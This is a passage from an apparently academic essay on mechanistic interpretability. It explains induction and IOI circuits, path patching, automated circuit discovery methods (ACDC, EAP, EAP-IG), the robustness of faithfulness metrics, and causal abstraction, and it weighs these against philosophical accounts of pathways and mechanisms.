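Saving the attention weights removes the nonlinear step in a head, but an MLP block has a nonlinear step of its own, at every neuron. Suppose a neuron passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If one path contributes 3 to its input and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs 1. Alone, the two paths would have produced 3 and 0. Their separate effects don't add up to the joint one, and there is no unique way to divide the 1 between them. (Many transformers use a smoother function, but the problem is the same.)

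The expansion still works between nonlinear steps. In a one-layer transformer, the product $W_I W_E$ gives the direct effect of each token on each MLP neuron's input, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_I$ maps the residual stream to the neurons' inputs. The product $W_I W^h_{OV} W_E$ gives the effect of an earlier token when head $h$ attends to it. These products are virtual weights, like those between distant layers. The neurons of the last MLP block also have a linear effect on the logits.

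In a deep model, one long path becomes many shorter ones that begin and end at neurons. Elhage and colleagues call their lack of progress on MLP blocks a major weakness of their work. These blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Because many attention heads also interact with MLP blocks, Elhage and colleagues expect an analysis of attention alone to cover less than the remaining third.

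### What a head copies and where it attends

In a one-layer attention-only model, each head's OV and QK circuits amount to two large tables. The OV circuit, $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$, has a row for every next token and a column for every token the head might attend to. Each entry is the amount by which attending to the column's token raises or lowers the logit of the row's token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries.

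The QK circuit determines where the head attends. Let $t_i$ be a vector with a 1 in the place of the token at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The score that the head at position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = t_i^{\top} W_E^{\top} W^h_{QK} W_E\, t_j ,$$

and the softmax function turns the scores for all available positions into the weights $A^h_{ij}$. The vector that the head computes at $i$ for this comparison is called the query, and the one it computes at $j$ is the key.

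Splitting the work between two tables causes errors. Elhage and colleagues found heads that help the model complete phrases such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit makes the head attend to "keep" from either "in" or "at", and the OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". Since the OV circuit has no access to the token at the current position, the same head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The researchers call these unwanted phrases bugs and found them often.

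### The induction circuit

In a model with two layers, the output of a first-layer head can enter the value, the query or the key of a second-layer head (the value is what the head copies). The induction circuit depends on the key. Take the prompt "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", in which GPT-2's tokeniser splits "Nathan" into "N" and "athan". The model should now predict "athan", and the simplest version of the circuit does so as follows:

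1. At the position of "athan", a previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back. It adds a vector to the stream there that encodes "the token before this one is N".
2. At the final "N", an induction head in the second layer computes a query from the current token, "N".
3. The induction head's key at "athan" includes the information that the previous-token head wrote. Query and key match, so this position gets a high score and most of the attention.
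4. The induction head's OV circuit copies the identity of the token at that position, which raises the logit of "athan".

A single layer can raise the probability of tokens that appeared earlier, but it can't check what came before them. When there is no earlier match, an induction head typically attends to the first token of the text and has almost no effect.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about which words follow each other are useless. The induction heads still attended to the right positions. They also examined the heads' weights, which don't depend on the choice of example text. A matrix that tends to map tokens to themselves usually has positive eigenvalues, and for all the induction heads, both the matching and the copying matrices had strongly positive ones.

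The previous-token head and the induction head together do a job that neither could do alone, but they remain separate components. Two heads come closest to merging when the output of one feeds into the value of the other. Their attention patterns then multiply together, as do their OV matrices, as in the double sum above, and the pair behaves like a single "virtual attention head". For example, two previous-token heads in a row act like one head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues say that such heads "act more like a single unit", but that composition through queries or keys can't be reduced in this way. Virtual heads contributed little in the two-layer model they analysed.

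The original diagram of the circuit showed the induction heads reading from a single first-layer head, but the code behind it had an error. The corrected diagram shows two of the induction heads also reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Testing one path at a time

Ordinary patching changes a component's output for everything that depends on it, while path patching changes the output only along a chosen path, so it can measure how one component affects another. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of paths.

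Their method gives each path its own copy of the input. Consider a network with two parts, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and skip connections around both. Its output is

$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 ,$$

where $x_0$ to $x_3$ are copies of the same input, one for each path. For illustration, let $f_0$ double its input and $f_1$ square it. If all four copies are 1, the output is 12. To test the path that goes through $f_0$ and then $f_1$, the experimenter changes only $x_3$, say to 0, and the output falls to 4. Patching $f_0$ itself would change $x_1$ as well, and the output would fall to 2.

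The method works even though squaring is nonlinear, so it also applies to models with MLP blocks. But the effects of separate paths no longer add up to their combined effect. Setting $x_3$ to 0 lowers the output by 8 and setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers it by 5, while doing both lowers it by 9 rather than 13. Path patching therefore measures how the output changes when a path changes, and the effects of separate paths aren't shares of a total.

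Experimenters usually patch a path in stages. They compute what the receiving part would produce if one of its inputs had come from another prompt, save that value, and insert it into another run. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat path patching as recursive patching, in which inserted values can come from earlier interventions. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) emphasises that the rest of the network stays untouched.

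Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test the minimal induction circuit in an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. They replaced the input along every path to the two induction heads that the hypothesis called unimportant, and measured how much the model's loss (its prediction error) changed on each token of ordinary web text. They then computed

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change under the hypothesis}}{\text{average change if no path through the induction heads matters}} .$$

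A hypothesis scores 100% if the loss stays the same on every token, and 0% if it does no better than the claim that the induction heads are irrelevant. The minimal circuit scored 28.2%. Paths were then added in three steps.

| Paths that count as important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Minimal circuit | 28.2% |
| Also paths from the same tokens through any first-layer head | 48.6% |
| Also paths from slightly earlier tokens, so that the match can cover three tokens | 55.2% |
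| Also paths that let one induction head recognise tokens likely to repeat | 73.5% |

The last step was necessary because one of the heads did more than continue repeated sequences. It also raised the probability of earlier tokens that tend to recur, such as "Newport" in an article about the musician Jon Batiste, regardless of what came before them. The paper's term for this is "parroting". So although the minimal circuit explains well how induction can work, it poorly describes what the induction heads do on ordinary text.

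Narrower behaviours can need far fewer paths. The same paper tested GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", with various numbers, which the model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. A hypothesis that kept only 8 of the model's 144 heads scored 98.0%. However, the heads were chosen by their individual effects, and path patching tests whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether it is complete. If several identical heads decided a prediction by majority vote, any majority of them would pass the test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining patching with other evidence. For a convincing circuit, patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples.

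### The induction circuit as a pathway

Neither Ross nor Glennan discusses transformers, so applying their categories takes some interpretation. Of Ross's four features, a fixed order of causal steps is the easiest to find. The previous-token head must act before the induction head, and the architecture prevents the reverse.

The circuit also fits the two features that concern description. A diagram with arrows from the token "N" to the previous-token head and on to the induction head's key shows what is connected to what, but not how the match works. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues similarly define localisation, the aim of path patching, as finding which parts matter without considering what they compute. The path expansion resembles Ross's maps of available connections, since it lists every possible path before anyone picks an effect to explain.

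In Glennan's terms, the weights are the g-paths, since they exist even when the model isn't running. A chosen set of edges, such as those of the induction circuit, is a route, and a single forward pass on the "Nathan" prompt is a journey. This distinction closely fits a result from Dong and colleagues, who prove that each term in their sum is the product of a weight part, which is the same for every input, and an attention part, which depends on the input.

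The fit isn't perfect, because the weights don't determine which token positions exchange information. In one prompt the induction head moves information from position 2 to position 10, and in another from position 40 to position 300. Unlike railway track, which is there before any train leaves, these connections between positions exist only during the forward pass. Glennan allows for journeys that don't follow an existing path, but only some of a transformer's paths exist in advance, and a path found by averaging over many prompts may not describe what happened on any one of them.

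### Whether anything flows

The remaining feature, flow, is harder to establish. Ross requires something to carry over from one step to the next, with some permanence or continuity. When a head moves information about "athan" to the final position, the original stays where it was. The head also changes the vector, projecting it into a smaller space and then writing it in a different direction. It is therefore not obvious what has carried over.

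Copying isn't a serious problem, because Glennan counts gossip and disease among the things that can travel, and people who pass on either usually still have it. Transformation isn't a problem in itself either. In the steroid pathway that both authors discuss, cholesterol becomes pregnenolone and then progesterone, but much of the material persists, and a chemist can tag and follow it. In a transformer, the continuity can only lie in what the vectors encode.

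There is good evidence of such continuity in the induction circuit. The experiment with random tokens shows that the circuit can handle arbitrary tokens, and the model's prediction depends on which token the induction head attends to. If the prompt contained "Nora" instead of "Nathan", split into "N" and "ora", the circuit should make "ora" more likely through the same weights. The replacement token works like a tracer, because the experimenter can predict how it will change the output.

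The case is weaker when an MLP block retrieves a fact. If a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the answer depends on the word "Colosseum", but "Rome" was not in the prompt to be carried forward. One could say that information about the landmark flows into the block and information about the city flows out, but the link between the two is causal dependence, which Ross does not consider enough for flow. Path patching also measures dependence, so finding a path with a large effect does not show that the same content travels along all of it. Showing that requires an experiment that tests a prediction about content, like the one with "Nora". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that in some patching methods, researchers assign a meaning to an internal state and use it to predict how the output should change.

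### Why a head attends where it does

A more serious difficulty is that the QK circuit determines which positions a head moves information from, but isn't part of the path that information takes. In the sum over paths, the term that raises "athan" runs from the embedding of "athan" through the induction head to the logits. The previous-token head isn't on this path. It affects only the attention weight $A^g_{ij}$, which the expansion treats as given. A head that copies earlier words in a one-layer model has a path of the same form, so a list of the paths that carry content to the prediction would not show what makes this circuit an induction circuit.

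The QK circuit plays a role similar to that of enzymes in metabolism, which pathway diagrams also usually leave out. But a metabolic pathway can stay the same when the enzymes differ, while the QK circuit determines which content moves as well as how much. If the induction head attended to "Mary" instead of "athan", the same OV circuit would raise the logit of "Mary".

A defender of the pathway view can reply that the QK side has paths too. One carries "N" through the previous-token head into the key at "athan", and another carries the final "N" into the query. Signalling pathways in cells often end by switching some other process on or off, so a path that ends in an attention score isn't strange. Elhage and colleagues expand the scores in just this way. With 12 heads in the first layer, the query and the key are each a sum of 13 terms, so every score of a second-layer head is a sum of 169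 products. The product that matters for induction is

$$t_i^{\top} W_E^{\top}\, W^g_{QK}\, W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_{j-1} ,$$

where $g$ is the induction head, $h$ is the previous-token head and $j-1$ is the position before the one to copy from.

This reply adds the missing connections, but the pathway description is still incomplete. The score is large only because the query and the key encode the same token, and neither path alone would produce it. Explaining why the head attends to "athan" requires describing how the circuit compares two tokens and what happens when they match. That explanation covers how parts interact, which belongs to a mechanism in the narrow sense.

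The QK side is also easy to underestimate in experiments. Suppose the matching position scores 8 and nine other positions each score 0. Softmax gives the match about 99.7% of the attention, and raising its score to 9 only increases this to 99.9%. Methods that estimate importance from the effect of tiny changes would therefore assign the key little importance, even though the prediction depends on it. Elhage and colleagues warn that such methods could hide the role of the token before the one the head attends to. In this example, that token is the first "N".

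How much holding attention fixed matters depends on the question. If the attention pattern is taken as given, a path through the OV circuit can explain how "athan" reached the prediction. But that path doesn't explain why the model predicted "athan" and not "Mary", and neither does any other circuit graph that holds attention fixed.

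## Circuits selected by their effect on a task

Listing the paths through a transformer doesn't sort them into circuits, so researchers usually choose a task the model can perform, interfere with the model's parts, and keep those that affect performance on the task. In Ross's terms, they drill down from an effect, as biologists do when they look for a mechanism.

### Six choices that fix a circuit

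Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a workflow that several published circuits share. It involves six choices. One of their examples is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads:

1. *A task.* The model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17.
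2. *Contrasting inputs.* In the "corrupted" version of each sentence the first year ends in 01, so almost any later year would fit.
3. *A measure of success.* The researchers take the probability of all numbers above 17 and subtract the probability of all the others.
4. *A kind of node.* Here the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks.
5. *A kind of ablation.* The value that passes along an edge gives way to its value on the corrupted sentence.
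6. *A cut-off.* Any edge whose ablation changes the measure by less than this amount is left out.

The edges included in a circuit depend on the cut-off chosen for their effect on the task. Suppose a model has three edges, and ablating them one at a time lowers the measure of task performance by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.02. The circuit contains the first two edges if the cut-off is 0.04, but only the first if it is 0.10.

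### The indirect object identification circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) contains the standard example of a circuit found this way. The task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56. The nodes are heads at particular token positions, and the method is mean ablation over contrasting sentences from the same template. The contrasting sentences use three unrelated names, so they keep the grammar but have no single right answer.

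Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the prediction. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) raised the logit of "Mary" most directly. These heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to. The researchers then looked for earlier heads that affect these heads' queries, then for heads that affect those, and so on back to the names in the prompt. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

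| Class of heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| Induction | Also signal that "John" is a repeat, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | Bring this information to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
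| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" from the last position and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | Take over when the name movers fail |

Together the heads find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference between the two names when only circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ is the same quantity for the whole model.

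- *Faithfulness* requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.
- *Completeness* requires $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ to be small for every set $K$ of nodes in the circuit. The circuit and the model should stay similar even when both lose the same parts.
- *Minimality* requires that for every node $v$ there is some set $K$ of other nodes in the circuit for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Every node should make a difference, at least once certain other nodes are gone.

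The second criterion, completeness, is needed because a faithful circuit can miss half of what a model does. If a model has two identical circuits in parallel, each sufficient for the task, then a circuit $C$ consisting of just one of them is perfectly faithful. But when $K$ is all of $C$, removing $K$ leaves nothing of $C$, while the model still performs the task using the other circuit, so the completeness gap is large.

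The IOI circuit did well on completeness when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning. The circuit passed the minimality test with every head having an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold. Faithfulness was a weak test, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, even though removing random sets or whole classes easily showed that it was incomplete.

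The count of 26 heads also depends on which parts of the model Wang and colleagues considered for the circuit. They never ablated the MLP blocks when they evaluated it. Removing any single block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore can't produce the behaviour without MLP blocks, which the circuit leaves out.

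Still, the explanation supports a prediction that could have failed. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning "John" again instead lowered the figure to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

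*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of prompts right on the same task. The difference from the 99.3% reported by Wang and colleagues is probably due in part to the measure. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John", even if some third word was more probable than both.

### Algorithms that select edges

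Tracing the IOI circuit by hand took a lot of work, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads and MLP blocks. Conmy and colleagues automated the last stage of the workflow with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It works as follows:

1. Start with the complete graph $H = G$ and a cut-off $\tau$.
2. Visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Replace the edge's value with its value on the corrupted prompt, and keep all earlier replacements in place.
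4. Measure how far the resulting predictions are from the full model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
5. If the divergence has grown by less than $\tau$, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

In symbols, ACDC deletes an edge $e$ when

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{e\}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau .$$

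The algorithm measures again after each deletion, so its results can differ from those of the three-edge example above, which scores every edge separately. Suppose two edges carry the same information and one is enough for the task. Scored separately, neither has an effect, so both are deleted and the circuit fails. ACDC deletes the first edge it visits, which makes the second essential, so it keeps the second. The resulting circuit works, but which edge it contains depends on the order of the visits. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order affected their results.

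For the task with years, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. A search that selects for good performance can easily miss heads that work against the right answer. On the IOI task, ACDC missed such heads, the negative name movers, when it measured logit difference, and with KL divergence it found them only at very small thresholds.

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate, in a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). Let $z_u$ be the output of node $u$ on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted one. If $L$ is the loss, the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

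$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L .$$

The gradient $\nabla_v L$ measures how steeply the loss changes with the input to $v$, starting from the clean prompt. Multiplying it by the change the replacement makes to that input predicts the replacement's effect on the loss, assuming the slope stays constant. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges. EAP then keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

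The assumption of a constant slope is often wrong. In a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP's scores and the effects they measured by patching ($R^2 = 0.27$). EAP still matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. They suggest running EAP first and then running ACDC on the edges EAP keeps.

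EAP is least accurate where the slope is flat, as when a saturated attention score makes the key in an induction head look unimportant. Suppose a model's score is $\min(a, 1)$, where $a$ is the activation on some edge, with $a = 2$ on the clean prompt and $a = 0$ on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the score from 1 to 0, but the slope at $a = 2$ is zero, so EAP estimates an effect of zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this by averaging the slope over several points between the two prompts. Their method is called EAP-IG, after the older technique of integrated gradients. With $z$ and $z'$ as the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts and $m$ as the number of points, the score is

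$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right).$$

They use $m = 5$. In the example above, the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so the average slope is 0.4. The estimated change is therefore $-2 \times 0.4 = -0.8$, compared with a true change of $-1$.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The difference was greatest where EAP missed one crucial edge. On subject-verb agreement, it missed the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, and its circuits failed completely until they contained about a thousand edges. Neither method did well on IOI. When they used the logit difference, both levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on actual patching quickly passed 80%. *When Attribution Patching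 Lies* (2026) proposed a second-order correction to attribution-patching estimates.

### How the score depends on the test

An experimenter can check a finished circuit at the level of nodes or of edges. A node-level evaluation ablates every node outside the circuit and leaves all connections among the remaining nodes intact. An edge-level evaluation also ablates connections between two nodes of the circuit if the circuit doesn't include that edge. If $i_e$ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest, the input to each node $v$ becomes

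$$\sum_{e = (u,v)} \left[\, i_e\, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u \,\right],$$

where $z_u$ is now the output of $u$ during the ablated run. Only the edge-level evaluation tests a claim about wiring.

Hanna and colleagues put the result on a common scale. If the whole model scores $b$ on clean prompts and $b'$ on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores $m$, its normalised faithfulness is $(m - b')/(b - b')$. A circuit that matches the model's score gets 1, and one that outperforms the model gets more than 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of circuits made of features, reports values from 0.07 to 3.48 for sentences that are ambiguous until a later word. A value of 3.48 is no better evidence than a low one that the circuit works like the model.

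In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders examined how much such scores depend on the measurement method. They compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described as a set of edges but evaluated by ablating nodes. When they ablated edges instead, at the same token positions, the median score rose from about 87% to well over 100%. Replacing average values with values from single contrasting prompts lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position. The scores also depended on the order of the two names in the sentence.

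The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the score is 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit. Scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but often not on individual prompts.

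Miller and colleagues found the same problem even in a model whose algorithm is fully known. A tool called Tracr compiles short programs into the weights of tiny transformers, and this model's program reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge in the model carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, which makes the edge necessary, but patching from another input leaves it unchanged, which makes the edge superfluous. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the true circuit but searched by patching from another input, so their algorithms appeared to fail. When the same kind of ablation was used to define the true circuit and to search for it, three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

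Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on whether tracking positions is part of the task. Similarly, whether the circuit includes the part of GPT-2 small that makes it predict a name at all depends on whether that prediction is part of the task. Miller and colleagues would use zero ablation to include this part, or ablation with average values to treat it as given.

### Published circuits under stricter tests

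Sensitivity to method might matter less if published circuits passed strict tests. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six circuits through three statistical tests that a perfect circuit should pass:

- *Equivalence.* On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- *Independence.* Once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the performance of the full model.
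- *Minimality.* Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing a random edge that the researchers have added to it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled with Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python descriptions | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Years greater than a given year | fail | fail | fail |

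The circuits that passed at least one test come from very small models. Both circuits from GPT-2 small failed all three tests. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for years, could be removed without making the circuit less faithful. The earlier finding that every IOI head has some effect is consistent with this, because Wang and colleagues could choose a favourable set $K$ for each head, and they tested heads instead of edges.

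Both circuits were nevertheless more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. A random selection of that size usually lacks some essential connection, so this result is good evidence that the methods find parts the task depends on. There is much weaker evidence that they find all of those parts and no others.

When Shi and colleagues used values from contrasting prompts, knocking out the IOI circuit did more damage than knocking out the complete model. A large drop after a knock-out therefore doesn't show that the circuit contained everything relevant.

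### The Lean study

Sheng and Fu studied the same problem in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (July 2026), using a task whose structure they controlled. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Four "atomic" tasks required a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from proofs of p and of q. Five "compositional" tasks combined rules, as in proving "(p and q) or r" from the same premises. They randomized the names and irrelevant premises but kept the rules fixed.

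Sheng and Fu mainly compared an ordinary model with one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. They extracted three kinds of circuit from each: a compact core that preserves the prediction, a broader graph that includes the parts that read, write and route information around the core, and a graph cut down until the loss reached a fixed limit. They then compared the ten highest-ranked heads using the same overlap measure that Li and Subramani used.

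For proofs that both models got right, the average overlap was 0.666, which corresponds to about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by taking heads in the order it listed them. That order was the same for both models, so it tended to select the same heads for both. When the researchers broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. A separate analysis without ties, based on EAP-IG, gave an overlap of 0.006, about what chance would produce.

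The experiment shows that a claim that two models share a circuit can rest almost entirely on a software default. It doesn't show that one model has several circuits for the task, because the low overlap is between two differently trained models. Repeating the extraction on a single model gave a much higher overlap, of 0.78 to 0.80, for groups of connections. But in the sparse model, random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77, so an overlap score means little without such a baseline. High overlap can also mislead because, as Hanna and colleagues note, two circuits can share many nodes while only one of them works on the other's task.

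Sheng and Fu compared models that had been trained differently before reinforcement learning. When they ranked the models by circuit size, the order was the same whether or not they treated a head's query and key as separate nodes, but it changed when they raised the limit on the loss from 0.04 to 0.08. Even when the order stays the same, the circuits may contain different parts.

The extracted circuit boundaries also partly predicted which tasks an ablation would impair. In the sparse model, the researchers ablated the parts of each compositional circuit that were absent from the corresponding atomic circuits. Accuracy on the compositional tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the atomic tasks stayed above 99%.

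### Whether a boundary can depend on a question

These findings invite an argument against treating circuits as parts of a network at all:

1. What belongs to a circuit depends on the task, the contrasting inputs, the measure and the cut-off, all of which the investigator chooses.
2. The boundary of a real part doesn't depend on anyone's question.
3. So a circuit's boundary isn't a real boundary.

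The second premise is too strong. Biologists also delimit mechanisms by the effect they want to explain, such as a worm backing away from a touch. The investigator chooses the behaviour, but experiments determine which neurons it depends on. Geiger and colleagues compare ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, where a deficit after damage to a region counts as evidence that the region helps to produce the behaviour. If a mechanism's boundaries were unreal because they depend on the effect the investigator chose, biology would have few real mechanisms.

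This reply works for only some of the six choices. The task and the contrasting inputs specify the phenomenon, and the kind of ablation often does too, as the compiled model shows. Someone who changes these is asking a different question and should expect a different circuit. The order in which ACDC visits edges, the way software breaks ties, and the order of averaging and dividing don't specify any phenomenon, so the comparison with biology doesn't justify a circuit's dependence on them.

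The cut-off is a harder case, although biologists also have to decide when a contribution is too small to count. Sometimes there is a clear boundary. In the three-edge example, every cut-off between 0.05 and 0.30 gives the same one-edge circuit, because there is a real gap between the strong effect and the two weak ones. The two-edge circuit exists only for cut-offs between 0.02 and 0.05, so it is more of an artefact. Real circuits seem to have a few strong parts and a long tail of weak ones. In the IOI circuit, a few heads account for most of the direct effect on the prediction, while others barely pass the 1% mark. The faithfulness of the sentence-processing circuits approached 1 slowly and unevenly as the cut-off fell. In such cases, there may be a fact about which parts are central but no fact about exactly where the circuit ends.

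Even where the reply succeeds, it supports treating circuits as mechanisms but not as modules, because selecting parts by their effect on one task does not measure how strongly they interact with the rest of the network or what else they do.

### Individuating by algorithm

Causal abstraction, the framework of Geiger and colleagues, is another way to decide what counts as a part. The investigator starts with an algorithm that might describe the network, assigns each of its variables to a set of neurons or directions, and tests whether the algorithm and the network respond alike to corresponding interventions. A set of neurons counts as a part if it plays the role of a variable in the algorithm.

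In one example from Geiger and colleagues, the input is four shapes, and the answer is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. A simple algorithm for this task uses two intermediate variables, $Y_1$ for whether the first pair matches and $Y_2$ for whether the second pair matches, and outputs "true" if $Y_1 = Y_2$. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which four neurons of the first hidden layer correspond to $Y_1$ and the other four to $Y_2$.

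To test the correspondence, they run the network on pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". On square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, only the second pair matches, so the answer is also "false". They then copy the values of the four neurons for $Y_2$ from the second run into the first. According to the algorithm, both pairs should now count as matching and the answer should become "true", which is the answer the network gives. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 experiments of this kind for each variable, and the network gives the algorithm's answer in all of them. For a trained network, the proportion of experiments in which the two answers are the same is a graded score of the correspondence.

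This is more demanding than checking whether a behaviour survives ablation. Geiger and colleagues show that ordinary circuit analysis is a special case of causal abstraction in which the algorithm has only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the connections outside the circuit are cut. The algorithm doesn't specify what the parts of the circuit compute.

Selection by effect and causal abstraction can also include different neurons. Causal abstraction groups neurons by what they represent, so it can leave out some that are causally necessary. In the handmade network, the output depends on neurons in the second hidden layer, so selection by effect would include them. Causal abstraction assigns them to no unit because they correspond to no variable in the algorithm.

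Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on part of the IOI circuit. They suspected that the duplicate-token and induction heads pass later heads the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Patching in outputs from sentences with altered position information lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. This is evidence about what the heads compute, which a faithfulness score of 87% cannot provide.

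Causal abstraction still requires the investigator to choose an algorithm to test, and Sheng and Fu point out that one network can fit several valid descriptions. At one extreme, the description "the input determines the output" fits every network and identifies no internal parts. A more detailed algorithm makes more predictions about interventions that could turn out wrong, so confirming them is better evidence that its variables correspond to something in the network.

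## Circuits traced on a single prompt

Most methods that select a circuit by its effect on a task treat a component as equally relevant at every token position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that these methods can therefore miss mechanisms that vary with position. Tracing a single forward pass avoids this problem and the need to average over prompts. In Glennan's terms, researchers who do this study a journey first and routes later.

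The best-known way to trace a circuit on a single prompt is to draw an attribution graph, a method Anthropic researchers published in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. One prompt in the second paper is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

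### Building an attribution graph

To get past the nonlinear steps in MLP blocks, Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for the blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations there are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, x^\ell\right),$$

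where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

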